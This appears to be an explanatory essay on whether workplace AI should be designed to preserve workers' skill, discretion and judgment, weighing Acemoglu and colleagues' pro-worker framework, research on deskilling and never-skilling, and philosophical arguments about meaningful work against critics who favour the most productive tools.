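# Should workplace AI be built to preserve worker skill, discretion and judgment?

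## What skill, discretion and judgment mean at work

Artificial intelligence (AI) often reaches workers as an assistant, a program that drafts text, writes computer code, flags a patient who may be ill or recommends the next step in a repair. An employer can judge such a program by output, meaning how much work people finish with it and how good that work is. An employer can also judge it by what those people can do, and what they are allowed to decide, after a few years of working with it. These measures can conflict. An assistant might raise a beginner's output on the first day but leave that person unable to do the job three years later when the system is down. Economists, physicians, computer scientists and scholars of labour disagree about how much weight the second measure deserves and how much output to give up for it, partly because they use one word for several things.

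### Skill, discretion and judgment

Skill is what a worker can do, and the plainest test of it is how well the person does the task without the AI. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) reserve "skills" for broad capabilities such as dexterity or analytical reasoning, and use "expertise" for the know-how behind particular tasks, such as welding or translating. Expertise commands high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. They compare American school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Lives depend on both jobs, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to guard a crossing in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of classroom training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A tool that makes expertise common can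 therefore cut a worker's pay even if the worker knows as much as before.

Discretion is a worker's authority to decide how to do the work, including when to follow or override a tool. Researchers on job design usually call it autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (Shirangi and Pittinsky, 2026) divides it into control over the timing of work, over decisions and over methods, and treats it as separate from the range of skills the job requires.

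British data support treating skill and discretion separately. The Skills and Employment Survey, which has sampled British workers eight times since 1986, asks employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports that the share of workers with high discretion fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024. Yet *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, reports that in the same survey the share who say a newcomer would need a graduate-level qualification to get their job rose from 31% in 2006 to 46% in 2024. A required degree is an imperfect sign of skill, and jobs with more than six months of training became less common over those years. But fewer workers than before are overqualified for their jobs, which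 makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to employers asking for unnecessary degrees. AI cannot be the whole reason for the loss of discretion, which had already dropped sharply between 1992 and 2001.

Judgment is the ability to decide well when rules do not determine what to do. Acemoglu and colleagues think most human work requires it, because there is no single best way to care for a cancer patient, write a legal brief or remodel a kitchen. A worker can be skilled at every procedure in the manual and still choose badly when faced with a fault it does not cover.

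A worker can have skill and judgment but lack discretion. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes the case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. She received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong, because the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient, and she needed a physician's approval to override it. Beebe had the skill to assess the patient and had formed a judgment, but she lacked the discretion to act on it. The rule may have been sensible, because a confident nurse can be wrong and untreated sepsis can kill. But a test of her ability would not have detected this constraint, and more training would not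 have removed it.

Workers can also have discretion on paper only. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. The companies described the algorithm as merely a guide. *Denied by AI*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, found that NaviHealth had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and that employees who strayed from it risked dismissal. The amended complaint in *Lokken* (2024), a lawsuit over denied care, alleges that the company deliberately limited its employees' discretion. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and that the suit has no merit. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes formal authority, which an organisation chart assigns, from real authority, which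 a worker can actually use. Real authority depends on whether front-line staff may act on the AI's output themselves or must pass it to a supervisor, and on what happens when they disagree with it.

### Deskilling, upskilling and never-skilling

"Deskilling" can mean that a worker loses a skill through disuse, or that an employer changes a job so that it needs less skill. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, mainly use the word for the change to the job. They call a worker's loss of skill "skill erosion", a term they take from a study of accountants who could no longer carry out one of their processes without the software that had been doing it.

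A job can come to require less skill without its workers losing any. Crowston and Bolici count as deskilling a chatbot that let inexperienced customer-service agents work at the level of experienced ones, because an agent no longer needs as much skill to perform well. No agent had to forget anything, and the novices may well have learned something. Workers can also lose skill that their job still requires. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that a group of Polish endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths unaided once they had begun working with an AI detector. The two problems also need different remedies. Regular practice without the tool might restore an endoscopist's ability to spot growths, but it would not help a veteran customer-service agent whose experience employers have stopped paying extra for.

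The older worry is about skill as a feature of the job. In the 1970s Harry Braverman's work set off a long debate over whether managers use machinery to separate planning work from doing it, and so tighten their control. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) restates the concern that workers who are easy to replace have less collective power. It also records the critics' reply that new technology can create demand for new skills even while it breaks up existing work.

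Upskilling, likewise, can mean that a worker gains skill or that a job comes to need more of it. Crowston and Bolici cite a paper mill, studied in the 1980s, where automation let production workers control more than the single functions they had run before, and the workers took over some of their managers' tasks. The two researchers expect deskilling and upskilling to occur together in most workplaces, which is a reason to distrust any claim that a tool simply raises or lowers "skill".

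Neither sense of deskilling covers the beginner who had no skill to lose. Two physicians, Berzin and Topol, used the word "never-skilling" for this in a Lancet article, *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025). A beginner fails to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of a trainee doctor whose AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses. The trainee gets no practice at drawing up such a list, much like a learner driver who has only ever travelled on autopilot. The output can look excellent all the while. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, mention a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail, and who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. (Berzin and Topol add "mis-skilling", in which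 a clinician picks up the AI's errors or biases.)

Never-skilling is harder to measure than skill loss. Researchers can compare an experienced worker's performance with their record from before the tool arrived, but a beginner has no such record. Measuring never-skilling therefore requires a comparison group who learned without the tool, and such groups will become scarce as adoption spreads. The evidence so far is limited. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, found many papers warning of never-skilling among medical students but few data, and the existing reports on AI and clinical skill often seem to contradict each other.

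### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate these distinctions with three imaginary products for one occupation, aircraft and avionics mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Most train in the military or at a federally approved school, then take federal exams for certification. Uncertified mechanics work under a certified one. The training and exams keep the expertise scarce, which supports the pay.

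The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and heat and distance sensors, with software that tells the wearer what to inspect and what to fix. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain an aircraft with it, and they hope eventually to replace the wearer with a robot. Until then, the mechanic does the physical work. The job immediately loses most of its skill requirement. A certified mechanic who followed the prompts for years would presumably lose diagnostic skill too, and a new recruit would never gain it, so the product could cause both kinds of deskilling as well as never-skilling. The mechanic has almost no discretion, because the software directs the work and the main qualification is a willingness to follow directions. Acemoglu and colleagues expect pay to fall even if the robots never arrive and airlines hire more mechanics,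 because airlines would stop paying for certified expertise they no longer needed. The airlines save money, and passengers probably do too.

With the AMT Assistant (AMT stands for the mechanics' job title), the mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay. The software asks follow-up questions, recommends tests and procedures, fills in the regulatory paperwork and forecasts when the plane will be fit to fly. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. In the story, its users make better diagnoses and reach expert level sooner. The effect on pay is mixed. Junior mechanics benefit because they can take on work that used to go to senior mechanics, who then face more competition. The senior mechanics keep their skill, but it becomes less scarce, so a policy aimed only at preserving what workers can do would not protect their wages.

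The Assistant's effect on discretion depends on the airline, because mechanics can choose whether to follow its recommendations only for as long as the airline allows it. If an airline disciplined mechanics for departing from the recommendations, as NaviHealth allegedly did with its forecasts, the Assistant would become much more like the Automator, with no change to its code. Holm and Lorenz (2022), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on skills at work in Denmark*, built their employee survey around this difference, separating computers that give workers orders from computers that give them information to use in their own decisions. They found that the two had different effects on skills at work. AI could augment skills, mainly in high-skill jobs, or it could tighten the pace of work and reduce autonomy.

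AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. They practise inspection and repair on virtual vehicles, then get live support from the tool in the field, though they still need supervision and real experience. They gain skill in tasks that almost nobody does yet. Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss discretion here, but a young field with few settled procedures would probably leave much to the mechanic's judgment, at least until those procedures are written. Pay benefits because demand is rising and there are few existing spacecraft mechanics to undercut. For this reason, new-task technology is the only one of their five classes of technology that they call unambiguously good for workers. The example depends on a booming industry, however. Software can help mechanics move into spaceflight faster, but it cannot create the vacancies, and spaceflight would have to grow enormously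 to employ more than a fraction of 161,000 people.

### AI at work in late 2026, and what is in dispute

The Assistant no longer sounds futuristic, and in some occupations the technology has advanced beyond it. By late 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A developer who works this way spends less time writing code and more time describing what is needed and checking the results. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted 1,535 survey responses on a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation. For development, quality and infrastructure work, the typical respondent would let AI produce the work but not make the decisions. For design and for work with people, the typical respondent wanted only suggestions. These developers were describing what they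 would accept, and employers may ask for something else. Outside software, AI use is more uneven. In one survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, though 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. Among the recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), one was learning from the spreadsheet formulas that a chatbot wrote and explained, and another said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT."

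The most basic dispute is whether that recruiter has a problem. Some hold that AI should preserve skill and discretion for workers' own sake, because their pay, bargaining power and job satisfaction depend on them. Others would build whichever tool is most productive and let unneeded skills disappear, as earlier generations did. Those in between would keep only the skills people need to supervise AI and take over when it fails. Anyone who wants to preserve some skill then has to show whether an assistant can be designed to leave its users more capable, and how much that would reduce output. Somebody also has to decide, for each workplace, what the tool does and when a worker may overrule it. That could be the developer, the employer, the workers or the state.

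## The case for building AI to preserve skill and discretion

People who want workplace AI to preserve skill and discretion give two reasons. One is that workers earn good pay when employers need what they know and cannot easily find it elsewhere. The other is that skilled, self-directed work is good for the person doing it, whatever it pays. Many people hold both views, but a person can accept either one and reject the other.

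### Pay and scarce expertise

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They accept that minimum-wage laws, collective bargaining and social norms also affect pay, but a new technology can quickly change whether a worker's expertise is needed or scarce. Employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly as translation software has improved. But the title "data scientist" is less than twenty years old, and in 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000.

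Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds and take most of their examples from electrical work. In the table, labour's share is the part of income paid to workers rather than to the owners of machines, software and other capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand stripper | Rises | Could rise or fall | Little change |
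| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Rises | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on device for reading blood oxygen | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |
| New-task | Ethernet, fibre optics, heating and lighting that sense who is in the room | Rises | Rises | Rises |

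Output per hour rises in every row, so an employer who measured only output could not tell the five apart.

Either cable stripper lets the electrician do the same job faster. The effect on pay is uncertain because the price of the work may fall. Suppose an electrician installs 100 metres of cable a day at $4 a metre, and a better tool doubles that to 200 metres. If competition lowers the price to $3 a metre, the electrician earns $600 a day instead of $400, but if the price falls to $1.50, the electrician earns $300. Labour's share hardly changes in either case because people and machines divide the tasks much as they did before.

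A robot that installs cable harms electricians in two ways. Builders no longer need them for that work, even if lower prices make demand for it soar. Their knowledge of cable installation also loses its value, whatever job they take next. This second loss is small if the task needs so little expertise that anyone could learn it in a few hours. Automation may still raise the wages of people who keep their jobs, because it makes production cheaper, but it reduces labour's share of income by moving tasks from workers to machines.

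The levelling example comes from medicine. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to take one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician with a pulse oximeter can now do it alone. The technician becomes more valuable, while the others become less scarce unless they can move on to harder cases. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on taxi driving, because newcomers no longer needed to know the streets. The number of American taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, and their earnings fell relative to the average. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge the opportunities this opened, but they do not call it good for workers, even though the new drivers far outnumber the old ones.

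Technology that creates new tasks avoids this conflict. Modern buildings need people who can plan, install and maintain networks and sensors, and nobody had that expertise before the equipment existed. As with AMT Liftoff, no existing worker faces a cheaper rival, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues call only this kind of technology unambiguously pro-worker. The effect is also large, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940.

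The label describes a pure type, but most real technologies mix several. Fibre optics presumably made some knowledge of copper wiring less valuable. New jobs also do not always need new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and paid little for them because almost anyone could learn the work. The gains may also go to different workers from those who lost out. After 1980, automation displaced many factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that required more education.

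Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of Hollywood screenwriters to show why workers object to some kinds of automation and not others. Writers welcomed the word processor, but AI was one of the issues in their 2023 strike, which ended in a contract with rules on its use. Both technologies save labour, so a general dislike of automation doesn't explain the different reactions. Studios pay screenwriters for knowing how to construct a story. A word processor lets writers apply what they know with less retyping, whereas a program that can produce a passable script could reduce what studios will pay for that knowledge.

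Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that replaces an expert must be nearly flawless, while one that assists an expert, such as a stethoscope, only has to be better than nothing. They describe an assistant from the electrical company Schneider Electric that drafts maintenance reports from sensor data and repair histories. Engineers correct the drafts, which has reportedly halved the time they need for a report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no wage data. Faster reports would not raise anyone's pay by themselves, so the prediction depends on engineers using the tool to take on jobs that were previously beyond them. The argument that AI is too unreliable to replace experts also weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Critics of their case include the economist Joshua Gans.

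### Skilled work as a good in itself

Philosophers of work offer a reason to care about a skill even once nobody will pay for it, which the economic argument does not. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four things that people want from a job besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. Excellence, the closest of these to skill, includes both developing an ability, such as good judgment, and achieving something with it, such as a fine piece of craftsmanship.

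Gheaus and Herzog argue that most adults have to work, and that work takes up much of their lives. Becoming excellent at something takes sustained effort, so people with a job and dependants can rarely do it in their free time. They cannot buy excellence either, so higher pay does not make up for a job that prevents someone from developing any ability. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that justice covers access to goods such as excellence, as well as income, at least in societies rich enough to meet everyone's basic needs. They acknowledge that much shorter working hours or a universal basic income would weaken the case for providing these goods through jobs.

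Gheaus and Herzog do not include discretion on their list, but it matters to them in other ways. Employees whose managers dictate every detail find it hard to experience work as something they do together with equals, which is what Gheaus and Herzog mean by community. They also cite Adina Schwartz, who argued that people systematically denied meaningful work become unable to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. If she is right, the harm of following a machine's instructions all day continues after the shift ends. Her claim is partly about psychology, and Gheaus and Herzog do not commit themselves to it.

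The philosopher Beate Roessler also argues from autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life. In *Sinnvolle Arbeit und Autonomie* (2012), she notes that most political theorists had thought a theory of good work either unnecessary or impossible. One of their reasons was that people disagree about what makes work worthwhile, and respect for autonomy means letting them decide for themselves. Her English article, *Meaningful Work* (2012), however, uses autonomy to argue for meaningful work. Part of her case is that most people must work to make a living, so they cannot opt out of work and its effects on them.

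Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, has a more specific worry, which she calls moral deskilling. She borrowed the idea from the debate that Braverman began and applied it to character. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts, by practising repeatedly in the right conditions. A nurse might have to choose many times between pressing a frightened patient and waiting before learning when to do each. If a machine makes those choices instead, the nurse may never learn, and may not notice what is missing. Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* applies this concern to robots that look after elderly, sick or disabled people. It points out that earlier writing on the ethics of such robots had neglected how caring for others benefits the caregivers. Vallor thinks the loss is avoidable and that new technology could also develop moral skill, although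 she doubted that market forces were pushing it that way.

Vallor has asked the same question about soldiers who use AI. Hovd, in *Tools of war and virtue*, responds that military institutions are themselves a source of ethical deskilling, in which case better software alone would not prevent it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, explain why judgment might be hard to replace. A targeting system can correctly identify an enemy combatant whom soldiers may lawfully attack, and still miss the features of the situation that make attacking wrong. They hold that a person of good judgment sees such features without applying a rule, and that if rules could capture this ability, engineers would probably have programmed it already. I̶f̶

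 that inference holds, it holds best for software that follows written rules. Systems that learn from examples can pick up patterns that nobody has written down.

So far the evidence for moral deskilling is mostly philosophical. *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, says the technologies are too new for long-term studies of people and proposes psychology experiments in the meantime. Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, is more certain. In a set of predictions for 2035, he wrote that language models and similar systems already undermine people's opportunities to practise virtues. He may be right, but nobody has yet measured that loss in workers.

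### Should anyone favour one idea of good work?

Some people do not want demanding work. One welder may enjoy difficult jobs, while another would rather have an easy one that pays more or finishes at three. Liberals usually think a state should not favour one citizen's idea of a good life over another's, and a law requiring skilled work seems to favour the first welder. Richard Arneson, whom Gheaus and Herzog quote, once objected that a right to meaningful work "arbitrarily privileges that good and those people who favor it". Libertarians add that a free labour market already caters for both welders. If interesting jobs attract more applicants, employers can pay less for them and must pay more for dull ones, so each worker can choose the mix of interest and pay they prefer.

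Gheaus and Herzog reply that real labour markets seldom offer this choice. Losing a job usually costs a parent with a mortgage far more than it costs the employer, which gives the employer power over pay and conditions. The worst-paid jobs are often the dullest too, the opposite of what the libertarian account predicts. I find no good answer to this

 in the libertarian account, at least for workers with few other options.

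Their second reply is weaker. They point out that labour markets already suit some people's values better than others', especially people who mainly want money and have someone else to look after the family. But by their own account, a state's neutrality depends on its reasons for a rule, not on who benefits. They therefore accept a mild form of perfectionism, the view that some things make a life go better and that the state may promote them. Their version applies at least to people who want these goods, so it would not push the second welder into a harder job. Clark (2017) goes further in *Good work*. He thinks the human good consists in developing and expressing our capacities, including that of being "skilled makers", over a lifetime of practice.

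In 1987 Arneson denied that anyone would have a compelling moral reason to intervene further to make work more meaningful in an economy of efficient, democratic firms that shared benefits and burdens fairly. He had changed his mind by 2009, and argued in *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* that perfectionism, paternalism or simple fairness to the worse off might require such intervention. Fairness is the most useful of these for persuading liberals, because it does not obviously depend on ranking ways of life. Althorpe, in *Meaningful work, nonperfectionism, and reciprocity*, thinks the burden of proof is still on those who want meaningful work to be a matter of justice. He finds that arguments like Schwartz's, which rest on how work shapes people, have limited appeal, and he looks for a defence that does not rely on perfectionism.

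Other writers who care about good work doubt that skill is central to it. Tyssedal's *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating social contribution. He argues that in most cases people will want to realise themselves through work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. Laaser and Bolton (2022) question the common assumption that low-skilled work is meaningless. These views weaken the case for sacrificing results to preserve skill. If a nurse's work is good mainly because it helps patients, a tool that helps more patients could make the work better even if it required less skill.

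Neutrality is a principle for states, and employers are in a different position. Whichever maintenance tool an airline buys, even if it buys none, its choice will suit some mechanics better than others. The airline could meet much of the objection by letting each mechanic decide how much help to take, but mechanics would have a real choice only if it did not penalise the slower ones.

### What workers say

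Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 42% of American workers who used AI on the job thought it would reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who did not. Using AI at work does not seem to reassure people, although the users may simply have had jobs that AI was more likely to affect.

Philosophers' claims about meaningful work would matter less here if AI mostly took over drudgery. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 familiar tasks on 33 questions, such as whether a task gave them freedom or a sense of accomplishment. They then had GPT-4o, a language model, imitate such ratings for about 10,000 tasks. Finally, they used an index based on patents to compare computer-based tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up with tasks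 it was less likely to affect.

Tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first layout, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student, involved more emotional awareness, face-to-face contact and relationships. Ranjit and colleagues warn of "mass demoralization", a loss of meaning and ownership that could happen even if few people lost their jobs.

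Their data don't fully support their warning. They counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When they used only the human ratings, the results for happiness and freedom held up, but the result for creativity disappeared. More importantly, the study measured how people feel about tasks that AI could affect, not how they feel after AI has affected them. An art director who uses AI to try twenty layouts may enjoy the task more than before.

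In the same study, 197 developers tended to prefer stricter AI systems than workers did, especially for education, management and social services, where workers preferred tolerant ones. A teacher who wants to accept late coursework without a heavy penalty needs software that allows exceptions. On this evidence, developers may not build in that discretion unless someone asks them to.

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed eight information technology (IT) workers, eight restaurant and bar workers, and eight doctors. The IT workers were the most hopeful about their skills. All eight already used tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot every day, and they expected to keep learning and to face new challenges. Seven expected to keep their autonomy or gain more. Six thought their work would stay stimulating because AI would take over the monotonous parts.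 The IT workers resemble the recruiter who was learning from a chatbot's spreadsheet formulas.

The doctors were more divided. Half expected to lose some autonomy as AI made decisions for them, and half expected less credit for their work. One explained that doctors earn respect by remembering small details about a patient that colleagues have missed. If AI reminds everyone of those details, patients benefit, but doctors can no longer stand out by remembering them. In Gheaus and Herzog's terms, the doctor would lose recognition, and perhaps some excellence, while contributing more.

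All eight restaurant and bar workers expected their social standing to rise because others would see that they could work with AI. The groups were small. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed them in early 2024 and asked them to imagine an AI of their own choice. Few of the doctors or service workers had used AI at work. Their answers are much stronger evidence of what people value in their jobs than of how today's systems affect them.

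### Where the two arguments disagree

A tool can raise pay while removing discretion. This is probably uncommon, because a worker who only follows prompts is easy to replace, which lowers pay. But it can happen where the work still needs a licence or a rare manual skill. Suppose the spacecraft mechanics who trained with AMT Liftoff were scarce and well paid, but their employer disciplined anyone who departed from the software's instructions. By the economic argument, Liftoff would be a success. Anyone who values self-directed work would see a serious defect in how the employer used it, and Gheaus and Herzog would add that the high pay does not make up for the lost discretion.

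Conversely, the AMT Assistant could cut senior mechanics' pay but leave them their discretion. On the economic argument, this is a loss for them. If excellence is what matters, the tool looks better, because more people attain excellence and nobody has to give it up.

The arguments also call for different remedies. A government could answer much of the economic complaint by taxing the gains from an automating tool and compensating the workers who lost income, but it could not give people excellence in the same way. Still, pay and respect are connected. In Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel traces much populist anger to working people's feeling that both money and prestige go to those who manage money rather than to those who produce valuable goods. Compensation would address only the complaint about money.

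Neither argument supports preserving all of workers' current skills. Technology that introduces new tasks can make old expertise obsolete while creating better-paid expertise, and people can excel in a new craft as well as in an old one. Only the moral-deskilling argument gives a reason to protect particular abilities, such as caring for a patient or deciding whether to use force, however much those abilities pay.

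Acemoglu and colleagues rely on both arguments when they compare two apps. Empowerment Companion, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, shows cleaners which product will remove a stain and how to use it, and checks the result by camera. Amazon Flex hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers through their phones. They guess that the technology is much the same, but they consider only the Companion potentially pro-worker, because it aims to support workers' autonomy while Flex apparently reduces it. Yet their definition of "pro-worker" concerns the value of expertise, and none of the five kinds of technology depends on who makes the decisions.

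They do have one economic reason to care about control, which is that a manager who can watch workers constantly has less need to motivate them with generous pay. But they cannot say whether employers would profit more from using the Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. They also suspect that market failures already steer firms away from pro-worker tools.

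## The case for building the most productive tool

The opposing view is that developers should build, and employers should buy, whichever tool gets the most good work done for the money. If the Aviation Maintenance Automator keeps planes as safe as certified mechanics do and costs less, airlines should use it, passengers should get cheaper tickets, and displaced mechanics should get help finding other work. People who hold this view can still care about workers. The economist Joshua Gans, for example, would generally prefer technology that raises labour's share of income, but he doubts that anyone can reliably say which AI does that.

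### Can a tool spread expertise and raise its price?

Gans's 2026 reply to Acemoglu and colleagues starts from their definition of a pro-worker tool as one that both expands what workers can do and makes their expertise more valuable. But a tool that gives more people a capability makes that capability less scarce, and so tends to make it cheaper. Gans compares this with education. Reading and writing paid very well when few people could do either, until mass schooling made them ordinary. Schools spread expertise just as pulse oximeters do, so by the same reasoning their effect on workers would be ambiguous. Yet Gans has never heard anyone deny that universal education is pro-worker. He accepts that workers' total pay might fall as expertise spreads, much as an industry's total profits fall when competitors break up a monopoly, but few people would defend a monopoly on those grounds.

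Acemoglu and colleagues had already conceded part of this, saying that expertise-levelling tools create winners and losers and that a technology can fail their definition and still be good for society. Their definition is also not strictly contradictory, because scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. If schooling doubles the number of people who can keep accounts while businesses' need for bookkeeping triples, bookkeepers can become more numerous and better paid. But nobody choosing a tool can count on demand growing that fast.

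Acemoglu and colleagues are less convincing about whose expertise should stay scarce. The mechanics who retrain with AMT Liftoff will be the established experts in a few years, and may resent a "Liftoff II" that trains their rivals even faster. Acemoglu and colleagues write that this "worries us less", since most people dislike competition in practice. They would also loosen licensing rules that stop nurse practitioners from doing some of what doctors do. A senior aircraft mechanic could fairly ask why, then, competition from juniors using the AMT Assistant should count against that tool.

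Even economists who want to steer AI in workers' favour classify the same tools differently. Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2021) gives navigation systems as an example of AI that complements labour, because they let people who don't know the streets work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker for much the same reason. Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recommends augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step. These devices are similar to the Automator, which Acemoglu and colleagues treat as pure automation. An official deciding whether to fund such a device as "labour-friendly" AI could find support for either choice.

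Gans's objection is much weaker against a test of what workers can do unaided. Graduates can use what they learned after they leave school, whereas people who use a pulse oximeter still depend on the device. An employer who cares about unaided performance can therefore consistently favour schooling, and the Assistant's practice cases, over the Automator. But to stay consistent, the employer must give up the promise that the skill will keep its wage premium.

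### Predicting what a tool will do to jobs

Gans also thinks that economists cannot predict a technology's effects well enough to promote one kind over another. He notes that Acemoglu and colleagues say only that a proposed AI aid for teachers "might" make teachers more effective and lead schools to hire more of them. The aid might equally let less-trained people teach, which would make it a levelling tool.

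The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, took up his argument in March in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026). The paper gives the example of cash machines, which many expected to wipe out bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Satellite navigation replaced map-reading, but it also helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. Designing technology around today's jobs could therefore prevent jobs that nobody has thought of yet. AEI adds that government planners lack the detailed, current knowledge that businesses have. The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that businesses know enough either. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he argues that inventors failed to predict how the last round of AI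 would affect jobs, at least in the short term, so they could hardly design the next round to have a chosen effect.

Economic theory also suggests that a tool that sounds friendlier to labour can be worse for wages. In Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 model, improving machines is often a better way to raise wages than improving workers. This holds when machines and workers depend on each other, which Korinek and Stiglitz consider the more realistic case. For example, a better digger makes its driver more valuable, but a technique that lets one driver do the work of two leaves drivers competing for the same diggers.

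Gans would start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels. He finds the answer from Acemoglu and colleagues too loosely connected to the policies they propose. But Korinek and Stiglitz do identify a market failure. When workers have bargaining power, a profit-maximising firm will choose technology that makes them easier to replace, even if it produces less, because the firm keeps a larger share of the output. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same argument. Anyone who wants the most productive tool should also object when a firm chooses a less productive one because it is more profitable.

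Some advocates of steering also have modest aims. At an event hosted by The Hamilton Project, which published the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, Autor spoke of "steering it modestly" towards social benefit, as far as people can. AEI, meanwhile, confidently forecasts that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will eventually follow. Korinek points out in the INET article that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median real wage has grown by barely 10%. Technology is only one possible cause of that gap, but wage growth can evidently lag behind output growth for longer than a career.

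Effects on skill are easier to check than effects on employment. Nobody could have predicted from the design of a cash machine how many branches banks would open. But a hospital can check whether its endoscopists have become worse at spotting growths unaided by switching the AI detector off for some procedures and comparing the results with earlier ones. So the difficulty of predicting a tool's effects is a strong argument against promises about jobs and pay, but a much weaker one against requiring tests of how the tool affects its users' skills.

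### When losing a skill is a fair trade

Even a loss of skill that an employer can measure may be worth accepting. The philosopher Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, argues that most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Telegraph operators' fluency in Morse code became obsolete along with the telegraph lines. In other cases, people lose a skill because a tool takes over drudgery. A neuroscientist Appiah knows uses a language model to draft the routine parts of grant proposals, and isn't bothered if he gets worse at writing them, because the tool gives him more time for research.

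Appiah calls his third kind democratising, and he illustrates it with a Boston bakery that the sociologist Richard Sennett studied. In the 1970s the bakers were Greek men who judged the bread by smell and sight and took pride in it. They also burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs lifting trays. By the 1990s a more varied group of men and women ran the ovens by tapping icons on a screen. Appiah sums up the change as "a wider gate, a lower wage". The newcomers got jobs that they might never have had under the old system, but they didn't learn the craft, and they knew that they weren't really bakers.

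Ride-hailing involved a similar trade-off. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67% of the average income in 2000 and 55% in 2018, but the large number of newcomers suggests that the work was better than their alternatives. A policy that protected the old drivers' street knowledge would have kept many of those people out and left passengers worse off.

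ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) that such technology should be judged from the standpoint of society, not of one firm or worker. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do something else and the country produces more. ITIF argues that many occupational skills transfer fairly easily between industries, so the remedy for disruption is training and help with changing jobs. But an electrician in her fifties may find new work quickly and still never recover the extra pay she earned for knowing how to install cable.

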